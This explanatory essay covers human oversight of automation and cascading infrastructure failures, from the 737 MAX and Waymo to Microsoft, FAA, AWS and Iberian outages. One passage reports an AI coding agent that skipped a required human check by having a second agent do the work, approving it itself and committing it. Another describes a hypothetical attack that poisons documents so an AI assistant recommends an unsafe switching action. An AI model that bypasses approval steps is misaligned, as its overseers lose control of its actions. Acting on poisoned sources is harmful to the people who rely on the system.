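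Partly because of these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The grade determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so an optimistic view of the pilots lowered the standard the machine had to meet.

Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to MCAS, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose drop. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Those crews had to interpret several symptoms at once, while the test pilots had only one fairly clear symptom to interpret.

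Three crews faced this kind of fault. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, noticed that the aircraft kept trimming its nose down. The captain turned off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return, then turned it off again and left it off. The crew landed safely.

On that aircraft's next flight, a different crew got the same false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots countered each push until the last few, which they didn't fully reverse. All 189 people on board died.

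The Ethiopian Airlines crew in March 2019 got further through the procedure. They discussed the cutout switches, which could stop MCAS, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabiliser was still out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about 32 seconds before the crash. MCAS then acted once more, and the crew couldn't complete the recovery.

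The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. Because Boeing used the same assumptions about those responses for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them, the NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers recheck other airliners. In 2002, a joint FAA-industry study had already noted that nobody had a method for estimating how likely human error was in a particular design.

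The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that it had not analysed the crews' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The first Lion Air crew's recovery shows that a crew could respond as Boeing assumed. But a safety assessment depends on how often crews will do so, which a single success can't establish.

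### When every car asks for help at once

One supervisor can often look after many machines if they don't all need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo's AI-driven cars were carrying passengers. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and social media videos showed several cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

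Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that they have made the safest choice. On the day of a power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in requests. A backlog formed, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service in the area and directed the cars to pull over.

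A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. On average, the number of people they keep busy is

1,000 × 1/120 ≈ 8

If the requests are independent, more than 15 will be in progress at once only about 1 per cent of the time, so a team of 15 looks comfortable. Now suppose a power cut makes each car need a minute of help every five minutes:

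1,000 × 1/5 = 200

The team of 15 can answer 15 requests a minute, so each car gets its turn about once every 67 minutes. It spends one of those minutes getting help, four driving and about 62 waiting, possibly in the middle of a junction. The company needs 13 times as many people, so working a little faster wouldn't help much.

These figures are illustrative, because Waymo hasn't said how many requests it received, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited. Its account is good evidence for the mechanism, since a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own service, but we can't tell from it how large the shortage was.

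Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It responded by giving the cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". The cars should then send fewer requests, but humans will also check fewer of their decisions. Whether this makes the streets safer depends on how well the cars judge those junctions alone. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require the company to prove it could handle an earthquake, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

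Staff who supervise AI agents could face a similar surge. If one bad software release breaks fifty services, fifty agents may pass their incidents to the same few engineers within minutes.

### Approval fatigue

A person who approves actions in advance doesn't face the same time pressure, because the system waits for an answer. But nearly every proposal is fine, so after weeks of approving them the reviewer may read less carefully. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are harmful, and an attentive reviewer stops 9 of them. If the same reviewer later stops only 5, then 5 harmful actions reach the live system instead of 1.

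The company may not notice when the reviewer gets tired. If she never rejects a good proposal, she approves 99.1 per cent of proposals when attentive and 99.5 per cent when tired. But the time she takes to review 1,000 proposals falls from about 33 hours, at two minutes each, to less than three hours, at ten seconds each. A manager who looks only at output could easily mistake her fatigue for efficiency.

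A better agent can let more harmful proposals through if its reviewer becomes less careful. Suppose an update halves the harmful proposals from 10 to 5, but the reviewer now stops only half of them instead of 90 per cent. The number that get through rises from 1 to 2.5 on average. The example depends on how much she relaxes, but the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues gives some reason to expect people to check a steady system less closely. Users of Claude Code, who approve nearly all of its permission prompts, may already be doing so.

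AI agents also give reviewers fewer clues about which proposals need closer review. Reed points out that engineers judge a colleague's suggestion partly by how hesitant the colleague sounds. An agent may use the same confident wording for a good proposal and a bad one.

A company could measure a reviewer's attention by planting harmful proposals that another program will block even if the reviewer approves them. Out of 20 planted proposals, an attentive reviewer would stop about 18 and a tired one about 10. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Planted proposals would therefore have to be rare, and reviewers should know that they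 exist.

Sometimes the request for approval never reaches a person. In a case Reed describes, an engineer asked Claude to add a translated phrase to some software and to check with him first. Claude gave the work to a second agent, approved the result itself and told the second agent to commit it. The approval step was only an instruction, as was Lemkin's code freeze at Replit. Reed collected such stories from colleagues in the industry, so they don't show how common this is.

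### Whether to preserve manual skills

Google doesn't intend to keep its engineers in practice at everything its agents now do. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when manual work can't keep up with the volume. They want engineers instead to set the limits on agents, oversee their behaviour and choose the verified incidents used to test them.

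Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get so little practice from real faults.

Bainbridge's and Google's views overlap more than they first appear to. Bainbridge accepted that people can't respond to a failure that unfolds within seconds. She wanted a reliable automatic response to such failures, and if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. Google isn't proposing to do without human expertise. They disagree about whether people can keep the expertise they need without doing the work themselves.

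For routine skills, Google has a good case. Few companies need an engineer who can move traffic between forty data centres by typing commands, any more than they need a clerk who can do the payroll by hand. Practising moving traffic manually would take time, and the engineer would still be too slow in an emergency.

Because AI Operator hands over the incidents it can't deal with, the engineer has to diagnose the hardest ones without practising on the easier ones, from which earlier engineers learned how the system behaves. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback, and that classroom teaching without practice leaves them with little they can apply.

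The role of architect may also depend on experience that the new arrangement no longer provides. Engineers can't verify the right remedy for a past incident, or say when a drain is dangerous, unless they understand how the service fails. Google's current experts learned much of this by responding to incidents. Bainbridge saw the same pattern in the plants of her time, where former manual operators supervised the automation with skills their successors couldn't be expected to have. A company could therefore follow Google's policy for ten years with good results and find the weakness only when its current experts retire.

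Simulators can fill part of the gap, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge proposed training operators in general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. She thought it odd to teach them to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Reed sees the same contradiction in software companies that tell on-call engineers to just follow the written procedure and then expect them to fix whatever it doesn't cover.

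### The moral crumple zone

When a human fallback fails, the person is usually easy to identify and may be blamed even if they had little control over what the automated system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

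Boeing expected the 737 MAX crews to act as a fallback by completing the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but they didn't complete it. The NTSB examined why Boeing had expected them to, and noted that experts generally want aircraft designed so that a human error has limited consequences. An investigation of only the pilots' actions could also be accurate, but it wouldn't give Boeing a reason to change the aircraft.

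Approval steps can unintentionally turn the reviewer into a crumple zone, the person who takes the blame when the system fails. If she approves a harmful drain, the log records her name and the time. It probably doesn't record that her manager expected 300 reviews that day, or that the agent's summary left out the evening peak. The company can truthfully say that a person approved the action, and it then writes "human error" in the incident report.

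Sometimes the supervisor does deserve the blame. A reviewer was careless if she had two minutes, a clear warning and only a few proposals to read, and still approved one without opening it. To judge whether a reviewer was at fault, an investigator has to ask whether a competent person in the same position could have noticed the problem, understood it, decided what to do and acted in the time available. Answering this requires records of the reviewer's workload, what was on her screen and how long she had, which the company has to start keeping before an accident.

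## How a local fault spreads through connected infrastructure

The time a supervisor has to step in depends largely on whether a failure stays where it started. Organisations that hand over control usually assume that one site can fail while the others carry on. But the connections that let healthy sites take over from a failed one can also overload the healthy sites. In a cascade, each failure puts more load on the parts still working or makes them more likely to fail.

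Recent cascading failures have cut off Microsoft's email service, grounded American airliners and blacked out Spain and Portugal. All three involved conventional automation, and investigators haven't attributed any of them to AI. They still help show what a bad decision by an AI controller could set off, because its effects would spread through the same kinds of connection.

### When the remaining sites take the load

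Suppose a service runs in Dublin, Frankfurt, Madrid, Milan and Warsaw. Each site can handle 100 units of traffic and carries 75. If a controller drains Dublin, the other four carry 93.75 each, just under their limit.

At the evening peak, each site carries 85 and the total is 425. The same drain puts 106.25 on each of the other four. If one of them fails under that load, the remaining three must carry 141.7 each.

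| Sites still running | Load on each, quiet hour | Load on each, evening peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 85 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 106.25 |
| 3 | 125 | 141.7 |
| 2 | 187.5 | 212.5 |

The overload grows with each failure. After the drain, the sites are about 6 per cent over their limit, but after the next failure they are 42 per cent over, so they are likely to fail sooner.

With N sites of capacity C, each carrying a load L, the service can lose one site safely only if

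L ≤ C × (N − 1)/N

If five sites each have a capacity of 100, each can carry at most 80 for the system to survive the loss of one site, and at most 60 for it to survive the loss of two. The spare capacity costs money every day but is only occasionally useful, so there is always some pressure to run closer to the limit.

The same command to drain Dublin is safe at the quiet hour but could bring down the whole service at the busy hour. A fixed rule that checks the load first would prevent this, provided it has the right figure for capacity. Suppose a software fault has cut each site's real capacity from 100 to 90, and nobody has noticed because no site has carried more than 85 since. The rule, still using 100, then approves a drain at the quiet hour. The load on each of the four remaining sites rises to 93.75, and they fail.

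An overloaded site doesn't have to fail completely. At a load of 106.25, each site could refuse about one request in 17 and answer the rest. The cascade starts when the sites accept every request, slow down, run out of memory and stop.

### Estimating the size of a cascade

A simple formula shows how quickly the expected damage grows as parts become more dependent on one another. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure causes R others, those cause R² more between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

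1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

An R of 0.5 gives an expected total of 2 failures, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. When R is already high, small changes have large effects. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected total, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade may continue until few working parts are left.

The size of a cascade varies widely around the average. Suppose R is 0.9 and the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for independent random events. About 41 per cent of initial faults will then cause no further failures, and rare, very large cascades will account for much of the average of 10. A company could see only small incidents for several years and wrongly conclude that its faults stay local.

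Engineers can estimate R from incident records. If 40 initial faults led to 200 failures, counting the initial faults themselves, the average is five failures per fault, and R is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. This estimate applies only to conditions like those in the records. In the five-site example, draining Dublin causes no failures at the quiet hour but may bring down all four remaining sites at the peak. The formula also assumes that R stays constant. When each failure adds load to the systems still running, R rises as the cascade proceeds, and the formula gives too low a figure.

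### When overload outlasts its cause

Sometimes an overload continues after its trigger has ended because something in the system, often the way users' software repeats failed requests, keeps it going. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

Suppose the Frankfurt site can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If an app on a user's phone gets no answer within two seconds, it resends the request, up to two more times. A network fault halves the site's capacity for a minute. A queue forms, waits exceed two seconds, and the apps start resending requests. Each request can now become three, so the site may receive as many as 2,400 a second.

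When the network recovers, Frankfurt can again answer 1,000 requests a second, but it is still receiving 2,400. If it answers them in the order they arrived, it spends its time on requests that the apps have already abandoned. Users get no answers, so their apps keep sending requests.

To end the overload, operators can cut new requests to below about 333 a second (1,000 ÷ 3), let the queue empty and then readmit users gradually. If Frankfurt's normal load had been below 333, it would have recovered without help. Between 333 and 1,000, it works well until something disturbs it, and then it can stay overloaded. Running every site at a third of its capacity would be very expensive, so companies usually accept some of this risk.

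*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) found that metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade. A controller can easily make such a failure worse. If it detects that Frankfurt is still failing and restarts the servers a few at a time, it reduces capacity while requests keep coming.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes, and many other Microsoft 365 services failed too. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

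The failure occurred in Microsoft's gateways, the servers that pass users' connections on to services such as email. In July, Microsoft had installed a fix on these servers that contained a latent defect, which took effect only under certain loads. Many tasks on a server then queued for the same internal resource, and the server eventually stopped responding.

Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they ran on older hardware, as Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports, citing the preliminary report. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, but the combination of conditions that arose in November did not occur during that time.

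The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three such conditions: reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from the communications app Teams, and peak demand in North America. Microsoft writes that this combination is normal and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, software automatically moved Teams traffic to a redundant gateway about 15 hours before the main outage, after a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out. This kept Teams running, but Exchange Online also used that gateway, so email now depended on a gateway carrying both services. Isolated servers began to fail in some regions.

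Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. If the same traffic spreads evenly over the remaining 86 per cent, each server carries about 16 per cent more than usual (1 ÷ 0.86). Microsoft says the loss of capacity had no effect by itself.

As American traffic reached its daily peak, more servers stopped responding. Traffic management software redirected their users to servers that still seemed healthy, as a controller does when it moves traffic away from Dublin. The extra load made the defect more likely to appear on those servers too. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers had stopped responding. If all the users had kept trying, the remaining fifth would have faced about five times their usual load.

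Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units so that a failure in one wouldn't spread to the others. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, this isolation failed "due to a separate issue", which the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna didn't describe in his summary. That failure let an overload during peak American usage become a global outage.

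Engineers needed about three hours to work out what was happening. A server gets more traffic both when demand rises and when other servers disappear, so an overload on one server doesn't reveal the cause. At 19:20 UTC, the engineers established that overall demand hadn't risen and that the load from missing servers was shifting to the rest. The response was also hard to follow. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, drawing on memos that Reuters reviewed, describes more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, with diagnostic information scattered across several tracking systems.

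When engineers put servers back into service, a backlog of traffic overloaded them and they failed again. This resembles a metastable failure, because the backlog helped sustain the overload. But many of the servers still had the defect, so they might have failed again even without the backlog.

### How Microsoft's explanation changed

Microsoft revised several parts of its explanation between the day of the outage and the final report of 20 November.

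| | Early statements | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the fault | At first, a network capacity upgrade; within days, a software fix from July | A software fix from July |
| Why 14 per cent of capacity was missing | An unrelated issue the day before | Planned maintenance to install a new version of the service |
| Why Teams traffic moved | A problem with Teams | A routing problem in the eastern United States |
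| Where 80 per cent of servers failed | The gateway as a whole | North America |

The figure for North America comes from El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The change in the explanation for the missing capacity matters because an "unrelated issue" sounds like bad luck, whereas Microsoft controls its own maintenance and might have kept more servers running through the American peak.

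In its first statement, Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". This denial was weak evidence at the time because the same statement gave a cause that the company soon replaced. Microsoft also ruled out AI tools in its final report, after a much fuller investigation. The company isn't a neutral source, since it investigated itself and sells AI products, but its detailed account explains the outage without any role for AI, and no public evidence contradicts it.

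The effects went well beyond Microsoft's own services. In the 60 hours after the outage began, people sent more than 7.7 million reports of service problems to the website Downdetector (Kehoe, 2026, *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*). Reports about Google's Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level, although Gmail was probably working. Kehoe thinks emails to Outlook users bounced and the senders blamed their own provider. Some British hospitals rescheduled procedures. These organisations had no technical fault of their own, but they all depended on the same company.

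### The American ground stop

The day after the Microsoft outage began, the FAA halted takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours. It was the country's longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials saw no sign that the two failures were connected, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026).

MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the latest explanation from FAA head Bryan Bedford. The trouble began at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing a copper telephone line with optical fibre. Technicians tried and failed to install a router there on 21 October. On 13 November, a flaw in the fibre line made the router hard to configure, but a technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood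 of messages on a backup copper line that spread through the network.

A router in Amarillo, Texas, which the contractor had installed about three weeks earlier, also began to malfunction. The network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. That is only 200 to 250 a second, but it made the older equipment unstable. Radio and radar connections became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

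The fault spread through the shared communications network. El Dorado carried only a small part of the country's air traffic communications, but its messages could reach equipment on which most of the centres depended. The instability affected backup lines as well as primary ones, so having two lines gave less protection than it seemed to. The network stabilised after technicians blocked the two sites and switched off the feature that was sending the messages. The overload ended once they removed its source, whereas a metastable failure would have continued.

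The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the switch from copper to fibre (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose Juniper division made the new routers, said earlier that they appeared to be working as intended and "did not fail" (The Vanguard USA, *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers*, 2026).

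These accounts could all be partly true, since two working routers can be incompatible and a bad installation can expose the incompatibility. But WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) notes that L3Harris hasn't explained why 68 devices of the same model were already running without such trouble. The flawed line in Bedford's account might explain why El Dorado was different, though it doesn't obviously explain what happened in Amarillo.

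On the evening of the ground stop, officials ruled out SMART, the FAA's new AI tool, as the cause. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it had no connection to the systems controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Investigators didn't yet know the cause, but a tool with no connection to the affected systems was unlikely to have caused the failure. The later findings about the routers support Duffy's statement.

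### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity shortly after half past twelve, Spanish time. In its final report (2026), ENTSO-E, the association of European electricity grid operators, attributed the blackout to several interacting factors, including power oscillations, poor voltage control and the rapid disconnection of power plants. Its explanation involves conventional equipment and human decisions, not AI.

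The fault spread from plant to plant through the grid's voltage. Power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Many plants were also helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid and strongly affects its voltage. When one of these plants disconnected, the voltage rose further, and more plants disconnected. The grid collapsed about half a minute after the first large losses, so an operator had almost no chance of intervening.

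Some of the operators' earlier fixes had added to the problem. Before the collapse, they had noticed power swinging back and forth across the European grid, so they connected more lines and reduced Spain's exports to France. This helped reduce the swings but also tended to raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Many wind and solar plants held a fixed ratio between ordinary and reactive power, so they didn't adjust as the voltage rose.

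Even the usual emergency response can make this kind of failure worse. When a grid loses generation, automatic equipment cuts off some customers to restore the balance between supply and demand, but this also tends to raise the voltage. A controller that relied only on that balance could therefore speed up the collapse by taking the standard action.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Charles Perrow argued that some systems will produce accidents like these however carefully people run them. He developed the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed that the valve had received the command to close, and operators assumed it had closed. Other readings led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they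 reduced the emergency cooling.

Perrow thought that complex interaction and tight coupling made such accidents unavoidable. In complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling leaves operators no time to work out what is happening. He called the accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, and he accepted that they might be rare.

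Perrow thought the risk came from complex interactions and tight coupling together. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. A university has many complex interactions, but it has enough slack to absorb most mistakes. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power because its benefits didn't justify the risk.

Perrow also argued that an organisation can't meet the management needs of a complex system and a tightly coupled one at the same time. A complex system needs the people closest to a problem to be free to investigate and improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs everyone to follow a central plan quickly and exactly, because there is no time for anything else.

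He also warned that safety devices add connections that can fail in new ways. In the Microsoft outage, for example, the automatic failover that protected Teams put more load on the gateway that served email, and redirecting users away from failed servers then spread the overload. Both measures would normally have improved the service.

### High-reliability research and Leveson's reply

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They spent time with air traffic controllers, electricity companies and the crews of American aircraft carriers. A carrier's deck is crowded with aircraft, fuel and weapons, and its crew changes constantly, yet serious accidents were rarer than the researchers expected.

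They found that the crews trained continually, checked one another's work and treated small errors as warnings. Senior officers gave the orders in routine conditions, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. On this view, an organisation can combine central planning with local judgement by switching between them.

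These studies show that good management can make dangerous work much safer, but they don't show that it can prevent every accident. The researchers chose organisations with good records, and a good record may partly reflect luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined American nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. He found a long series of dangerous near-misses, and some safety measures had added to the danger. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

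Nancy Leveson, whose STPA method treats accidents as failures of control, thinks both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system of reliable parts can still be unsafe. The Mars Polar Lander's software followed its requirements when it shut down the engines too early. More backups or more careful operators wouldn't have corrected those requirements.

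In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because he gives too little weight to better design. Engineers can remove unnecessary connections and add slack. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. They also argue that the high-reliability researchers mostly studied organisations whose work was already well understood and fairly loosely coupled, so their conclusions may not apply to new technology.

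A person can make a sensible decision with the information available locally and still cause harm elsewhere. For example, an operator who moves traffic away from a failing site in Dublin may not be able to see the load in Milan, which may have to take that traffic. Local decisions are safe only when their effects stay local or when something else checks the whole system.

The Microsoft outage offers some support to both Leveson and Perrow. The company now plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide up gateway capacity and change how Teams responds to failures, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Leveson recommends this kind of design change. But Microsoft already had barriers between its capacity units, and they failed for a reason unrelated to the original defect, as Perrow would expect.

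According to IBTimes UK, an executive relayed in an internal Microsoft memo Lamanna's remark that the component had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". High-reliability researchers could argue that an organisation that treated small failures as warnings might have investigated them more seriously. However, the remark doesn't show that investigating any of them would have revealed the July defect.

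Perrow's theory is hard to test, because after an accident an investigator can nearly always find complexity or tight coupling. It is more useful as a warning about where to look. Leveson's approach gives engineers more that they can act on, since they can often cut a connection even if they can't predict every failure that might spread through it. But they have to know the connection exists, and in both American cases, people learned something important about the connections only after the network failed.

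### What an AI controller would change

By early December 2026, investigators had not attributed any publicly documented collapse of national infrastructure to AI. This is only weak evidence that AI is safe in such systems, because few AI controllers have enough authority to cause a collapse.

An AI agent's speed matters mainly because it could act many times before people understand a fault. If an agent had taken one action a minute during the Microsoft outage, it could have taken 180 before the engineers understood why their servers were overloaded. An agent wouldn't necessarily make the cascade itself faster. The protective equipment on the Iberian grid acted within seconds, while Google's AI Alert takes about two minutes to investigate an alarm.

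An agent with broad permissions may also affect more systems than a program that controls only traffic. It could respond to a single alarm by moving users, restarting a database and changing a security setting. If its diagnosis is wrong, it can damage systems that had no direct connection before. When several companies use the same model, their agents may make the same mistake for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure.

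*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could create connections of this kind. In its hypothetical example, an electricity company uses an AI assistant that reads manuals, maintenance records and supplier notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays the repair. A map of the company's power lines wouldn't show this connection, because it runs through a shared document.

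The example is useful for finding weak points, but it is little help in estimating how likely they are to cause an accident. Thapa and colleagues reviewed existing literature and sorted the risks into categories, and didn't measure how often AI spreads failures between systems.

Diagnosis would probably become harder too. Microsoft's engineers had to distinguish the original fault from the effects of automatic redirection, whose rules they could look up. With an agent, they would also have to find out what it had done and why. If it had restarted some servers and changed the settings of others, two servers with the same original fault might show different symptoms.

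The branching formula shows how much an agent's choices could matter. If R is 0.8, an initial fault leads to an average of five failures, counting the first. An agent whose repairs disturb other services might raise R to 0.9 and double the total to ten. An agent that recognises overload early and refuses some requests might lower R to 0.6 and halve the total to 2.5. No published figures show which effect is more common.

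Microsoft plans to use AI agents to help its engineers analyse system health data. An agent limited to this work could still mislead the engineers and waste time they need, but it wouldn't add to the cascade by moving traffic itself.

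## Automated systems that act on one another

Two controllers can each work as designed and still cause a failure together. They may change the same record in an unlucky order, which engineers call a race. They may react to each other's actions in a harmful feedback loop, with each reaction provoking a larger one. They may make the same mistake at the same moment, so that neither corrects the other. Engineers who test each controller alone can easily miss these problems.

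### The race that deleted DynamoDB's addresses

Late on 19 October 2025, Amazon's software deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services store their records in DynamoDB, so they began to fail too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the failure to a fault in conventional automation and doesn't mention AI.

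To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. The directory returns the addresses of load balancers, machines that pass requests on to the database. AWS constantly adds and removes load balancers, and DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of directory records, so software keeps them up to date. A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the ones to use and gives each a share of the traffic. Three programs called Enactors then copy the plan into the directory. Each runs in a separate Availability Zone so that updates can continue if one fails.

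Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then goes through DynamoDB's addresses, retrying any that another Enactor is updating. An Enactor usually finishes so quickly that one check is enough, but that night one was unusually slow. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events follows Amazon's account.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use at the main address |
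|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9, then gets delayed | Idle | 9 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying | Applies plan 50 to every address | 50 |
| 3 | Reaches the main address and applies plan 10 | Starts to clean up old plans | 10 |
| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 10 because it is long out of date | None |

Both Enactors followed their rules. The slow one had made its check, but the result was out of date by the time it acted. The fast one deleted a very old plan, as its clean-up process was meant to do, but the slow one had just put that plan into use. Without the deletion, DynamoDB would have run on an old list of load balancers, many of which probably still worked. The race was possible only because AWS ran more than one Enactor, to protect against losing one.

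Deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation couldn't repair the damage. AWS doesn't describe the inconsistency in more detail, but it evidently affected all three Enactors, so having spares didn't help. The Planner could still write good plans, but none of them could reach the directory. Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

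AWS calls the interaction between the Enactors unlikely, but even an unlikely race can happen regularly if a system makes enough updates. Suppose a race has a one-in-ten-million chance of occurring during each update, and software makes one update a minute in each of 39 regions. That is about 20.5 million updates a year, so the race would occur about twice a year on average.

### How the recovery went wrong

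DynamoDB was working again in less than three hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14. Recovery attempts by other automated systems caused much of the delay.

The first was the software that manages the physical servers behind EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. For each server, it holds a lease, a temporary record that it must renew every few minutes. It can't start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. The overload continued after DynamoDB had recovered, as in a metastable failure.

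AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies, then at 4:14 a.m. limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that ran the management software. The restarts emptied those machines' queues, and every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m.

The next problem involved health checks, automatic tests that remove a machine from service if it doesn't respond. New virtual machines were now starting before their network settings arrived, because the software that distributes those settings also had a backlog. Some healthy machines therefore failed a check, left service, passed the next check and came back. Repeatedly removing and returning machines slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Some customers' applications no longer had enough machines to handle their load. At 9:36 a.m., engineers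 switched off the automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped.

A smaller failure kept customers from reporting any of this. The AWS support site had moved to another region as planned. Its designers had planned for cases where the system holding account details did not respond, but that system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

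In the health-check case, engineers restored service by removing a controller that had taken working machines out of use. AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain it. The main share indices were already down more than 4 per cent that day when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, wrote the report together.

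They traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program to sell them. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report, which says the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

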